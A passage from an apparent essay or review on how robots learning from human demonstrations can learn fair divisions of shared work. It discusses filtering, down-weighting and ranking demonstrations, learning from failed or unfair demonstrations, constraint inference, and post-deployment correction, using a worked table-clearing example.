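Many filters look for demonstrations that differ from the rest, on the assumption that mistakes are rare. Suppose 100 pairs, each a man and a woman who are equally able, clear the table. In 70 pairs the woman moves 18 items and the man 6, and in the other 30 they move 12 each. The women move 16.2 items on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.7. Women in the unequal pairs are 1.8 items from this average, and women in the equal pairs are 4.2 items from it. A filter that removes every pair in which the woman's count is more than 1.5 standard deviations from the average would remove all 30 equal pairs and keep all 70 unequal ones, raising the women's share of the work in the data from 67.5% to 75%.

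More sophisticated methods can share this weakness. Tangkaratt and colleagues' method learns from mixed demonstrations without labels, but it assumes that more than half of the data comes from good demonstrators, which they call a typical assumption for learning from noisy data. The assumption is reasonable when errors are accidental, but it fails when an unfair custom is widespread. If only 30 of 100 pairs are fair, such a method cannot detect that the majority is unfair.

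An outside standard solves this particular problem. Everyone here is equally able, so the 40% rule, which worked badly for A and B, would reject the 70 unequal pairs and keep the 30 equal ones.

In *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, Bedi (2026) tested the difference between unusual and harmful demonstrations, though for skill rather than fairness. A simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a goal. Bedi planted faults in 40% of the demonstrations and checked whether seven scoring methods could find them. Each method's score was the chance that it ranked a random clean demonstration above a random faulty one, so guessing would score 0.5. A standard outlier detector scored 0.97 when the faults were mostly shaky or cut-short movements, but 0.54 when the fault was opening the gripper too early and dropping the object.

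An unfair division is more like the early release than the shaky hand. Every movement in it may be smooth and competent, and the error is a consistent choice, which doesn't average out as more demonstrations come in. Two methods that looked at where the arm went, and not only at the statistics of its actions, did detect the early release, with scores of 0.86 and 0.76. But detecting the fault didn't guarantee a better robot:

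| Training data | Task success |
|---|---|
| All demonstrations, faults included | 36.0% |
| Kept by the 0.76 detector | 37.3% |
| Kept by the 0.86 detector | 48.0% |
| Clean demonstrations only | 62.7% |

These figures come from one small simulation with three runs per condition, and Bedi chose faults that would reveal differences between the methods. Bedi expects the numbers to change in larger tests but the general pattern to hold.

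### Which fair pairs the filter loses

Suppose 20 of 100 demonstrations are unfair, and a detector catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the fair ones. It removes 16 unfair demonstrations and 8 fair ones. That leaves 76, of which 4 are unfair, so the unfair share falls from 20% to about 5%. The same detector gives quite different results on other data:

| Unfair at the start | Unfair removed | Fair removed | Left | Unfair share of what is left |
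|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 8 | 9 | 83 | 2% |
| 20 of 100 | 16 | 8 | 76 | 5% |
| 70 of 100 | 56 | 3 | 41 | 34% |

More than half of the removed demonstrations are fair when unfairness is rare, and a third of the remaining ones are still unfair when unfairness is the norm. A stricter threshold removes more unfair demonstrations but also more fair ones. If the detector caught 95% of the 20 unfair demonstrations but flagged 30% of the fair ones, it would leave only 1 unfair demonstration but remove 24 fair ones.

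The 8 fair pairs in the middle row are unlikely to be a random selection. Among fair pairs, a detector that relies on item counts will mostly flag those whose counts differ for a good reason. Say 10 of the 80 fair pairs include a disabled person, and the detector flags 6 of those 10 and 2 of the other 70. The overall false alarm rate is 10%, but it is 60% for pairs with a disabled member and about 3% for the other pairs. Removing the flagged pairs leaves 72 fair demonstrations, and only 4 of them show how to share work with a disabled partner.

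In their survey of robot learning, Londoño and colleagues warn that training on unrepresentative data favours the groups with more data and makes predictions worse for the others. A filter like this one would make representative data unrepresentative, and the robot would perform worst with the people the filter was supposed to protect.

An audit should therefore compare how many demonstrations the filter keeps from each group. One possible benchmark is the 80% rule, which Liu (2021), in *Fair Policy Learning*, traces to a recommendation by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. It requires the rate of favourable outcomes in the disadvantaged group to be at least 80% of the rate in the privileged group. The filter keeps 40% of the fair pairs with a disabled member and 97% of the other fair pairs, a ratio of 0.41, so it falls far short of the benchmark. The auditor needs to know who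 is disabled and which pairs were judged fair. The ratio is also imprecise because the smaller group has only 10 pairs.

The audit should cover the trained policy as well as the data. Bedi argues that the only proper way to judge a curation method is to evaluate the trained policy, and the same applies here. The auditor can train the robot on the remaining demonstrations, let it work with both fast and slow partners, and score the resulting divisions of labour.

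### Dropping, down-weighting or asking

Dropping a flagged demonstration is simple and keeps anything unfair in it from reaching the learner. But it also discards any skill the demonstration showed. A pair who split the work unfairly may still show how to pass a heavy dish. In *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to put a pen in a cup and found that it did slightly better with all the demonstrations than with only the better half. They suggest that this harder task needed the extra data, even though much of it was poor.

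Down-weighting flagged demonstrations instead of dropping them keeps some of the skill. In the example, 8 of the 24 flagged demonstrations are fair, so the designer could give each flagged one a weight of a third. The fair pairs with a disabled member then count as 6 demonstrations instead of 4. But the 16 unfair flagged ones also regain a third of their influence, which raises the unfair share of the total weight to 11%, about twice what it would be if the designer dropped every flagged demonstration.

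A human reviewer could do better than either by watching the 24 flagged recordings. A reviewer who judged them all correctly would put the 8 fair ones back, leaving 84 demonstrations, 4 of them unfair. Finding those 4 would mean watching recordings that the detector passed, and a random ten of those 76 would include at least one of the 4 only 44% of the time.

Reviewers also judge by their own standards, so a reviewer who thinks it natural for women to do the clearing up will approve the pairs the designer wanted to remove. Showing each recording to several people, including people in B's position, makes this less likely and would also show which cases are disputed.

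### Learning weights from a few judgements

People don't need to judge every demonstration. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2019) reports that confidence scores, which describe how good a demonstration is, greatly improved imitation even when only a small portion of the demonstrations had them. But these scores depend on who gives them. *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2021) points out that a careful person may give the same demonstration a lower score than an optimistic person would.

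Zhang and colleagues ask people only to put a few demonstrations in order, from best to worst. Their method learns a weight for every recorded action by repeating three steps:

1. Work out how the learner's parameters would change if it trained on the demonstrations with their current weights.
2. Test these trial parameters on the ranked demonstrations, and shift the weights in the direction that reduces the ranking errors.
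3. Train the learner with the new weights.

The learner infers a reward function as it learns. A ranking error occurs when this function puts two demonstrations in the wrong order. If a person ranked a 12/12 demonstration above a 6/18 one, but the inferred reward is 5 for the first and 7 for the second, the penalty is 2. The weights then shift towards actions that help the learner correct the error.

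With rankings for 5% of the demonstrations, this method earned the highest average reward in all four of Zhang and colleagues' tests, which covered three simulated bodies and a real robot arm. Its lead over the next-best method was statistically significant in two of the tests, including the one on the real arm. Those rankings were based on how well each demonstration did the task, so to use the method for fairness, someone would have to rank perhaps five of the 100 table recordings by fairness instead. Five recordings can hardly include every reason for an unequal split, so the choice of recordings would matter a great deal.

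A ranking can also help a learner do better than its demonstrators. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reproduces the average gap between two people's workloads, however large. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) introduces T-REX, which learns a reward function from ranked demonstrations, then trains a policy to maximise it. On two simulated running tasks, its policies did significantly better than the demonstrations. In principle, a robot could use T-REX to learn to divide work more fairly than any pair in the recordings.

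The difficulty is knowing where to stop. Suppose a person watches A and B and correctly ranks 12/12 above 9/15, and 9/15 above 6/18. At least three reward functions fit this order:

| Reward function | Best division (A/B) |
|---|---|
| Smaller gap in item counts | 12/12 |
| Smaller gap in effort | 18/6 |
| More items for A | 24/0 |

All three produce the same ranking of the recordings, because A does too little in each recording. A learner that settled on the last one would have A clear the whole table. The designer can rule this out by adding an example in which A does too much, such as a 22/2 split that the person ranks below 18/6. A recording of 18/6 ranked above 12/12 would rule out equal counts. A ranked set should therefore include unfairness in both directions, and the designer may have to stage one direction if the real recordings contain only the other.

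### Curation methods for robot data

In 2025 and 2026, roboticists published several methods that rank demonstrations automatically. They designed the methods to make robots succeed more often and tested them by success rate. This doesn't measure fairness, because a pair who clear the whole table have succeeded even if one of them did most of the work.

Hejna and colleagues score demonstrations by mutual information, which measures how much one learns about one thing from observing another. For states S and actions A, it is

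I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

H(A) is the variety of actions in the data, and H(A | S) is how unpredictable an action remains once the state is known. A good set of demonstrations therefore contains many different actions, each predictable from the state. The method compresses the states and actions into short lists of numbers, estimates each action's contribution from how close its nearest neighbours are, and averages the contributions over each demonstration. The designer keeps the demonstrations whose average is above a threshold. On one simulated task, this improved performance by more than 10% over training on all the data, and on a harder one it was the only method tested that improved on that baseline.

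Predictability is a questionable measure of how well people share work. Hejna and colleagues note that people's actions are harder to predict when they depend on something the robot can't observe. If A takes B's heavy items only on days when B's shoulder hurts, and the data don't mention the shoulder, A's kindness looks like noise and can lower the score. Hejna and colleagues also acknowledge that long pauses can score well, because someone standing still is easy to predict. A partner who idles while the other works could score well for the same reason.

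Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, instead ask how each demonstration affects what the robot later achieves. Retraining the robot without each demonstration in turn would answer this, but it would take far too long. Influence functions estimate the answer from the training gradients, which show how each example pushes the policy's parameters. The designer trains a policy, lets it attempt the task m times, and gives each attempt τ a return R(τ) of 1 for success or −1 for failure. In simplified form, the score of a demonstration ξ is

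score(ξ) = (1/m) · Σ R(τ) · influence(ξ, τ)

where the influence measures how much ξ made the actions in that attempt more likely. If a demonstration has an influence of 0.3 on a success and 0.5 on a failure, its score is (0.3 − 0.5)/2 = −0.1, and the designer would consider removing it.

One of Agia and colleagues' experiments resembles the case of the 70 unequal pairs. A real robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. In two-thirds of the demonstrations the bin was slid into place, and in the rest it was picked up first. The researchers then changed the bin's weight distribution so that sliding no longer worked. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. After they filtered or selected demonstrations by influence, the robot succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts. The mutual information method gave the rarer strategy lower scores because its movements varied more,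 and the robot kept sliding the bin. Scoring demonstrations by outcome can therefore keep good but rare ones that scoring by regularity would discard.

The formula would also work if R(τ) were 1 for a fair division and −1 for an unfair one. The demonstrations that made the robot act unfairly would then get low scores, even if they were the majority. Agia and colleagues didn't try this, and it would take more work than their experiments. They used 25 attempts for each real task, and here every attempt would need a human partner and someone to judge the result. It would also still be unclear how many demonstrations to remove. In their simulations, about 15% of the data was enough for one task, while on another, removing almost any demonstration did harm.

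In *Quality over Quantity*, Lee, Min and colleagues (2026) use influence functions and a small set of good examples to score demonstrations. They compare the gradient of each recorded action with those of the example actions, keep the closest match, and average these matches over the demonstration. With ten successful examples, the method picked out successful demonstrations almost perfectly in a simulated task, and the robot then succeeded 99.2% of the time, against 76.0% for the best competing method. For a real robot grasping a banana, the success rates were 86.7% and 56.7%.

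A designer could supply ten fair demonstrations as the examples, but the comparison might not detect unfairness. Lee and colleagues left the reaching movements out of their simulated examples because successful and failed demonstrations shared them. Fair and unfair recordings of the table share nearly all their movements, since people reach, lift and carry in the same way whether they move six items or eighteen. The recordings differ in how many items each person moves in total, which can't be read from a single movement unless the recorded state includes a running count. The choice of examples would also determine what counts as fair. If all ten showed equal counts, a 16/8 split could score badly for the same reason as under the 40% rule.

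### Methods that do measure fairness

Liu's master's dissertation builds fairness into learning from demonstrations. It adds a penalty for unfairness to inverse reinforcement learning, so that the learner imitates the experts while reducing differences between groups. The designer doesn't have to decide which demonstrations to throw away, and can keep the skill in all of them. Liu applied the method to records of doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The method addresses fairness between groups of patients, not between two people who share a job, and it needs to know each patient's group.

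*DemoShapley* (2024) tests how a method of choosing demonstrations affects gender bias in a language model's predictions. The demonstrations are solved examples in the model's prompt. The method builds on Shapley values, which credit each example with the average improvement it brings when added to different subsets of the others. The model predicted people's incomes from 16 or 32 examples, and its bias generally grew as the examples became less balanced between men and women. Examples chosen by this method consistently led to less biased predictions than those chosen by other methods, and the predictions were also highly accurate.

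That result may not carry over to shared work. In the income test, men and women had high incomes equally often, so predictions that favoured one gender had to be partly wrong. At the table, an unfair split need not make the result worse, because the crates fill up just as well when one person does most of the work.

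## Using unfair demonstrations as examples of what to avoid

A designer who finds an unfair demonstration can keep it as a negative demonstration, an example of what not to do. Londoño and colleagues want robots that work alongside people to learn this way.

### The case for learning what not to do

They argue that recognising unfairness is easier than specifying perfect fairness, so a robot could learn what to avoid and choose freely among the remaining options. They apply the same idea to movement, where a robot could learn which motions make people uncomfortable and keep to the others. They expect the limits to differ between people, since an elderly partner may interpret fast movements as impatience.

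They support this with psychological studies of everyday injustice, claiming that people tend to agree about which situations are unfair and universally reject them. They add that unfair behaviour often makes people want to correct it. They also take from law the view that one has to define unfairness to recognise fairness, and they cite the philosophers Hume and Rawls as treating unfairness as a basic element of moral and political judgement.

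These sources make the idea plausible but don't establish it. Unfairness could be basic to moral judgement even if people disagreed about most cases of it. One of the psychological findings is also a problem for the proposal. People tend to emphasise different standards when they describe unfairness they have experienced than when they describe unfairness they have only witnessed, and someone who labels recordings is only a witness. Londoño and colleagues, whose paper reports no experiment, also say that a useful account of unfairness has to consider the content of the situation, the social setting and the people affected, which makes unfairness sound harder to recognise.

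### Objections and replies

A robot that avoids the unfair divisions it was shown may still divide work unfairly in other ways. Suppose it takes A's place at the table and has learned not to leave 18 of the 24 items to B. It could move 12 items itself and leave B the 12 heaviest. If each heavy item takes B five units of effort, B spends 60 units, more than the 54 needed for 18 ordinary items.

Londoño and colleagues can reply that the robot would still imitate the fair demonstrations, in which decent partners seldom leave all the heavy items to someone with a bad shoulder. The unfair demonstrations would then rule out the worst of the remaining options. This works as long as the new job resembles the recorded ones, but if no recording contains heavy items, neither set of demonstrations helps the robot divide them fairly.

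Another objection is that people who agree about grossly unfair splits may not agree about the disputed range between 12/12 and 18/6, where much everyday work falls. One reply is that the robot can leave the dispute unsettled, letting its partner choose any split within the range and refusing only those outside it. For partners who work together often, a designer can also limit the total difference in their working time across jobs. A 12/12 split takes B three minutes longer than A, so a limit of 30 minutes would rule out an eleventh such split in a row. A limit on the ratio of their times wouldn't do this, because the ratio stays at two to one however many jobs they split this way.

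The labels can also reflect the labeller's bias. Someone who thinks it natural for women to do most of the clearing up may label a woman lazy for stopping after half of it. Such a mistake does more damage here than in filtering, where wrongly dropping a fair demonstration loses only one example, because a learner that treats the demonstration as negative moves away from fair behaviour.

Using only good examples doesn't remove the bias, because the designer also has to judge which examples are good. A labeller can also give a reason for each negative label, which other people can check. But if the whole group accepts an unfair custom, its members may agree on the wrong labels.

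### Inverse reinforcement learning from failure

The simplest way to use a bad example is to do the opposite. *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that maximises its own reward while staying as far as possible from the states a bad demonstrator visited. This makes sense if everything the demonstrator did was wrong, but it would steer a robot away from any skill shown by a pair who divided their work unfairly.

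Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, addressed this problem with what they believed was the first IRL method to learn from successful and failed demonstrations together. They started from a later form of the maximum entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues, and kept its requirement to match the average features of the successful demonstrations. For each feature k, let μ_k be the policy's average, D_k the average in the successes and F_k the average in the failures. In slightly simplified notation, the learner has to

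maximise H + Σ θ_k z_k − (κ/2) Σ θ_k²

subject to μ_k = D_k and μ_k − F_k = z_k

H is the randomness of the policy's actions, given what the agent has seen so far. z_k is the policy's distance from the failures on feature k, and θ_k is the weight on that distance. The constant κ (λ in the paper) keeps these weights small. So the policy has to match the successes and, within that limit, be random and unlike the failures.

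The solution gives each feature two reward weights, wD_k for the successes and wF_k for the failures, which the learner adds together. Training repeats four steps:

1. Find the policy that suits the current weights, and compute its average features.
2. Change wD_k by −α(μ_k − D_k), where α is a small step size.
3. Set wF_k to (μ_k − F_k)/κ.
4. Reduce κ a little, until it reaches a minimum.

Because κ starts high, the failures hardly count at first. Their influence then grows gradually, which keeps the weights from swinging back and forth.

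Suppose that fair and unfair pairs both put all 24 items in the crates, but the average gap between partners is 2 items for the fair pairs and 12 for the unfair ones. With κ held at 10 for simplicity, the weights from the failures might develop like this:

| Feature | Policy early on | wF early on | Policy later | wF later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items in crates | 20 | −0.4 | 24 | 0 |
| Gap in item counts | 6 | −0.6 | 2 | −1 |

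Early on, the failures discourage the robot from filling the crates, since the unfair pairs filled them too. But the successes encourage it a little more in each round. Once the policy puts all 24 items in crates, it no longer differs from the failures on this feature, and the failures' weight on it drops to zero. The weight against the gap grows instead. The method can therefore learn from demonstrations that are only partly bad.

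Requiring the policy to match the successes also limits what the failures can contribute. If both sets start from the same tables and use the same features, matching the successes fixes the policy's feature averages, and therefore how far they are from those of the failures. The failures may speed up learning, but they can't change the result.

The method allows a separate set of features for the failures, an option Shiarlis and colleagues leave to future work. This would give the failures more influence, but it could also make the robot overshoot a fair division. Say the extra feature is A's items minus B's, which is −12 for a 6/18 split. A robot in A's place that moves 12 items scores 0, so wF is 12/κ, which encourages it to move more. The weight keeps growing past this fair division and reaches 36/κ at 24/0.

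Shiarlis and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a target without hitting a moving obstacle. In one version, the failed demonstrations were the opposite of the successful ones. In another, the failures reached the target but also hit the obstacle. In a third, the successes showed only how to reach the target, and the failures showed only collisions. Judged by the successful demonstrators' reward, the method did better than ordinary IRL in all three. In the third version alone, it was also better at avoiding what the failures showed. A simulated factory task also gave good results.

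They also used 47 recordings of an expert steering a real telepresence robot politely around people. For safety, they recorded the 59 failures in a simulator, where the driver deliberately ran into people, followed them or stood next to them. The method again scored higher on the reward fitted to the good recordings, but it was no better at avoiding the bad behaviour, apparently because imitating the expert was enough to avoid it. These tests ran for only 30 or 60 rounds of training, so part of the method's advantage may have been that it learned faster. Shiarlis and colleagues had not yet run a learned policy on a physical robot.

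Their deliberately bad driving suggests a way to collect unfair demonstrations. Two people could act out a 6/18 split without anyone being exploited, though they may make the unfairness more obvious than it usually is.

### Newer methods

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that robotics needs much more data on bad behaviour. They compared people's judgements with the scores that three models gave to videos of robots at work. For videos of robots picking up and placing objects, the models ranked 72% to 77% of pairs as people did. For tool use, the figure was 52% to 62%, hardly better than guessing. In one video, a robot knocked a lid into a bowl it had been told not to touch, and all three models kept raising the score.

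Tian and colleagues blame the shortage of failures in datasets, which is partly due to researchers filtering them out. They report that one of the models matched people's judgements more closely after they gave it videos of real failures as examples. They didn't study fairness, but a model trained only on fair partners might make a similar mistake and reward a pair that finishes the job but divides the work unfairly.

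More bad data doesn't help automatically. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, trained a robot to cross cluttered rooms using recordings of successful trips and collisions. Their method has two parts. One estimates how promising each action is in each situation, and learns from both kinds of recording. The other chooses the actions, and learns only from the successes. The collisions can therefore lower the estimated value of dangerous situations, but the robot never copies the actions that led to them. The table gives the average results in three simulated rooms:

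| Training method | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Copying successes | 82.2% | 13.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on successes only | 83.3% | 12.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on successes and collisions mixed together | 80.8% | 14.8% |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 85.3% | 10.9% |

Mixing in the failures without giving them a separate role gave the worst results. The differences are modest, given that each method's collision rate had a standard deviation of 1.6 to 3.7 percentage points. A robot that kept the roles separate when learning from people sharing work would copy only the fair pairs and use the unfair ones to recognise when a partner has too much to do. But a person would have to label the unfair recordings, whereas a robot can detect a collision by itself.

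In *OSIL*, Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026) study a problem closer to unfair sharing. They have a few demonstrations that achieve the goal in an unacceptable way, such as driving that runs red lights, and a large unlabelled set that also achieves the goal, with varying amounts of bad behaviour. A pair who clear the whole table but divide the work unfairly fit the first group well.

The learner first trains a cost model, which gives each action in each state a cost between 0 and 1. If C(N) is the total cost of a known bad demonstration and C(U) the total cost of an unlabelled one, with later costs counting for less, the model's probability that the first is worse is

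P = exp(C(N)) / (exp(C(N)) + exp(C(U)))

When the totals are 3 and 1, for example, P is 0.88, and training pushes it towards 1. The learner then imitates the unlabelled demonstrations as closely as it can while keeping its own expected cost below a limit. Burnwal and colleagues report that the learner outperformed the best earlier method by a factor of nearly 2.8 on simulated navigation and speed-limit tasks.

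The method allows some bad demonstrations in the unlabelled set because it assumes that unlabelled demonstrations are, on average, less costly than the known bad ones. This assumption is weaker when an unfair custom is widespread, because the model then learns a difference that doesn't exist from most comparisons. Someone also still has to choose the limit on cost, which acts as a fairness threshold.

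*SafeMIL*, an earlier method by the same researchers (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025), uses multiple instance learning, which takes a label for a whole recording and works out which steps are likely to be bad. This could save the labeller some work, since they could mark a recording as unfair without identifying when it became so.

Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, use good, bad and unlabelled demonstrations together. If d describes how often the learner takes each action in each state, and G and B describe the same for the good and bad demonstrators, the learner has to minimise

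D_KL(d ‖ G) − α · D_KL(d ‖ B)

Here D_KL measures the difference between two distributions, as in Villin and Dimitrakakis's method. The first term pulls the learner towards the good demonstrators, and the second pushes it away from the bad ones. Hoang and colleagues prove that the objective is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a false minimum, as long as α is at most 1, meaning that the good examples count for at least as much as the bad ones.

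For a single choice without later consequences, and α below 1, the solution is d ∝ (G/B^α)^(1/(1−α)). The table applies this to four ways of dividing the items, with invented frequencies and α = 0.5:

| Division (A/B) | Good demonstrations | Bad demonstrations | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6/18 | 10% | 80% | 0.3% |
| 12/12 | 45% | 10% | 49.5% |
| 18/6 | 44% | 9.9% | 47.8% |
| 24/0 | 1% | 0.1% | 2.4% |

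The learner almost never leaves B 18 items, although a tenth of the supposedly good demonstrations did. But it chooses 24/0 more than twice as often as the good demonstrations did, only because 24/0 is so rare in the bad set. Under the same formula, biased labels can also change the result considerably. Suppose the labeller counts only items and so thinks that 18/6 exploits A. If the bad set is then 40% 6/18 and 49.9% 18/6, the learner chooses 12/12 about 80% of the time and 18/6 only 15% of the time.

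Hoang and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets from simulated walking bodies, robot hands and a kitchen. Each dataset had one good demonstration, a few bad ones and many unlabelled ones. On a scale where the expert usually scores about 100, the method averaged 94.1, against 78.8 for a version that ignored the bad demonstrations. A simpler method, which adapted an earlier one to use bad data, averaged 9.2. However, the bad demonstrations mostly came from unskilled agents. Hoang and colleagues also acknowledge that they assumed accurate labels, which may not be available in practice.

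Sometimes nobody can confidently call any of the demonstrations good. In *No Experts, No Problem*, Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2025) present a method that learns from bad demonstrations and others of unknown quality. The method might suit a group in which people can recognise gross unfairness but can't agree on a fair example.

### Inferring a constraint from good behaviour

A learner can also work out what to avoid without seeing anyone do it. In inverse constraint learning, the designer already knows the reward and the learner infers the limits that the demonstrators respected while pursuing it. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) sets out the procedure. The learner first trains a policy to collect as much reward as possible. It then looks for a constraint c that best separates this policy π from the experts' policy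 π_E:

c = argmax [ J(π, c) − J(π_E, c) ]

J is a policy's total score when c marks the states it visits. The best constraint therefore marks states that the learner visits and the experts avoid. The learner then trains a new policy that satisfies the constraint, and repeats the process.

At the table, the reward might be for finishing quickly. If skilled pairs keep choosing an 18/6 split over the faster 16/8, the learner can infer that some rule prevents them from giving B eight items. If they choose 16/8, it infers no rule, because the aim of finishing quickly already explains their choice.

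Even in the first case, several rules fit. The rule might be that B gets at most six items, or that B's effort can't exceed A's. On a table with 12 items, the fastest division is 8/4. The first rule allows this, but the second doesn't, because B would spend 12 units of effort and A only 8.

With constraint learning, people don't have to demonstrate bad behaviour, which matters most when the behaviour is dangerous. Researchers are still developing the approach. In Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, the learner balances caution against the chance of a higher reward. One example in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) is collision avoidance for a simulated quadcopter.

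These methods depend on demonstrators who follow the rules. Guo, Wang and colleagues make the same assumption in *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, where they infer social norms together with the contexts in which they apply. One of their simulated agents is a waiter at a party, who should go to guests who want something and keep out of the way of the others. If the demonstrators regularly ignored one kind of guest, an agent trained this way could learn the discrimination as an exception to the norm of serving people.

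### Relearning after deployment

Unfairness may become visible only after a robot has worked with many people. *From Learning to Relearning* (2021) proposes a way to correct it at that stage. Hurtado, Londoño and Valada developed the idea for robots that move among people and discuss it through case studies, such as a cleaning robot in a shopping mall.

One of their examples is an existing navigation model that sets a private zone around each person based partly on gender. Its rules never allow the robot to come near a woman. A guide robot that used this model would keep further away from women and might lose contact with the ones it was guiding.

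Their framework has the robot keep a log of its decisions, then analyses and corrects its behaviour in four steps:

1. Sort the logged experiences into clusters of similar ones.
2. Measure how strongly each cluster is associated with each protected characteristic on a list.
3. Compare each association with a threshold set for that characteristic.
4. If an association is too strong, penalise the behaviour in the reward function and train the policy again.

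Suppose a robot has cleared tables with 100 people, half of them women. In one cluster of 40 jobs, it left most of the heavy items to its partner, and 30 of the 40 partners were women. One simple measure of association is the share of women in the cluster minus their share overall, which is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. If the threshold is 0.2, the robot gets a penalty and relearns.

Londoño and colleagues later wrote that the method still needs a human supervisor to name the attributes on which the robot's policy is unfair. If the supervisor doesn't name disability, for example, the robot won't check for it. Hurtado and colleagues suggest that clusters could signal a problem even without demographic information, but someone would then have to find out what the people in a cluster have in common.

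The supervisor also has to decide which differences are justified. Hurtado and colleagues accept that a robot may move differently around older people, and they apply relearning only where there is no good reason for the difference. If a robot gave fewer items to people with bad shoulders, its allocations would be strongly associated with disability, and a careless supervisor could train it to stop even though the difference is justified.

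Removing an association doesn't guarantee fair treatment either. A robot that left 18 items to every partner would treat men and women alike, so it would pass this check. The method also needs many partners before it can find a pattern, so it suits a shopping mall better than a home with two people.

### Correction by the people affected

Londoño and colleagues want a robot to adjust immediately when people around it say it is being unfair. They point to research in which a person corrects a robot by physically guiding its arm, and to a method that uses human feedback to update a robot's policy while the robot works.

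If the robot starts on a 12/12 split and B corrects it by handing back six items, the robot learns that B prefers 18/6 in this situation. It can then change its reward function to favour what distinguishes the new split from the old one. But the new split gives B fewer items, less effort and less time at the table, and B may have handed the items back for any of these reasons, or because the robot was standing too close. The robot could often find out which by asking B a short question.

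Someone also has to notice an unfair division before it can be corrected. *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) calls failure detection a critical prerequisite for human correction. Its robot detects its own failures by checking whether its contact with objects changes as expected, and a person then shows it how to recover. An unfair division gives no such signal, so B has to notice it, decide that it is worth mentioning, and interrupt the work to say so.

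This puts the burden of complaining on the person who is already worse off. A new employee may not want to seem difficult, and someone with a hidden disability may have to reveal it to every new robot. Others may not know that the robot treats their colleagues better. If the robot treats silence as approval, it will learn most from the people who find it easiest to complain.

Suppose a robot assigns 12 items each to A and B for the first job, and after each complaint moves one item from the person who complained to the other. If A complains after each of the first six jobs and B never does, A will have 6 items and B will have 18 by the seventh job. Responding to feedback will have led the robot to the grossly unfair division it should have learned to avoid.

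Designers can ease this burden on B. The robot could ask both people privately after each job, so neither has to start a complaint. Bystanders could also report problems, though their standards may differ from those of the person affected. Londoño and colleagues suggest that a robot might one day infer how fair its partner finds the work and use complaints only to correct its guess, but they consider current models too simple for this. A preset limit would help even if B never complained. If the robot could never give B more than 12 items, A's first complaint would not change the division, and the robot would have to tell A why.

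## Applying a learned norm with a new partner

Both people in the recordings get tired, but the robot that replaces one of them does not. A rule for sharing a burden between two people now has to divide the work between the remaining person and a machine that isn't burdened by carrying a plate.

Suresh, Gui and Doshi (2023) made this kind of substitution with a real robot in *Dec-AIRL*. They recorded four pairs of people sorting onions at a conveyor, with each pair doing ten rounds of ten onions. Both people inspected onions and threw the blemished ones into a bin. From these recordings, the learner inferred one reward function for the pair as a team and a separate policy for each worker. A robot arm then followed one worker's policy while a person took the other worker's role.

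The main aim was to stop the two workers from getting in each other's way. Over 2,304 recorded situations, the learned policies led to 27 clashes, such as both reaching for an onion at once, compared with 96 and 153 for two earlier methods. In five live rounds, the person and the robot caught three of the four blemished onions on average and threw away two good ones. Two people caught all four and threw away one good one.

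Suresh and colleagues didn't measure how evenly the pair shared the onions, and their robot couldn't keep track. Its policy depends on where the onion and the gripper are, whether the onion looks blemished, and whether both workers are reaching at the same time. The robot would therefore behave the same after sorting nine onions as after sorting one.

### What a robot's effort counts for

Suppose a robot takes A's place at the table and works as fast as A did, at four items a minute. B still moves two items a minute and spends three units of effort on each. How much B has to do depends on what the robot carries over from the recordings:

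| What the robot carries over | Items (robot/B) | B's minutes | B's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal counts | 12/12 | 6 | 36 |
| Equal time | 16/8 | 4 | 24 |
| Equal effort, as if the robot tired like A | 18/6 | 3 | 18 |
| Equal effort, with the robot's effort at zero | 24/0 | 0 | 0 |

If the robot's effort is counted as zero, the two can have equal effort only when B does nothing. The models of concern for others are just as sensitive to how the robot's effort is counted. In Villin and Dimitrakakis's model, A takes items from B only if A's λ is above 1/3, but a robot with no costs clears the whole table if its λ is above zero. With a λ slightly below zero, like those of the hostile chefs in the newest simulations, it would leave everything to B if it had no other goals. A small error in estimating A's concern could therefore change B's share from nothing to all 24 items.

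A designer can prevent this by giving the robot a notional cost for each item. If that cost equals A's, the robot behaves as A would have. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lagomarsino, Merlo and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, mentions systems that count the robot's power consumption when they assign work. But the robot's owner pays for the electricity, and it isn't obvious why B should carry more plates to reduce that bill.

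The robot also has to recalculate the division for each partner. Suppose C replaces B and can move items as quickly and easily as A. Under the equal-effort norm, a robot assigned the same effort per item as A should split the items 12/12 with C. If it had memorised 18/6 as the fair split, it would give C only 6 items, as if C also had a bad shoulder. Suresh and colleagues suggest that a future learner could have different reward functions for different types of team-mate.

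### Equal shares, all the work, or the work people value

One answer to the substitution problem is to keep equal shares and treat the robot as a colleague. B can check this rule by counting. It also protects people who are paid by the item, since they lose money whenever the robot takes more. But equal shares protect each of two people from having to do the other's work, and a robot doesn't need that protection. At a 12/12 split, B spends 36 units of effort without any benefit to the robot.

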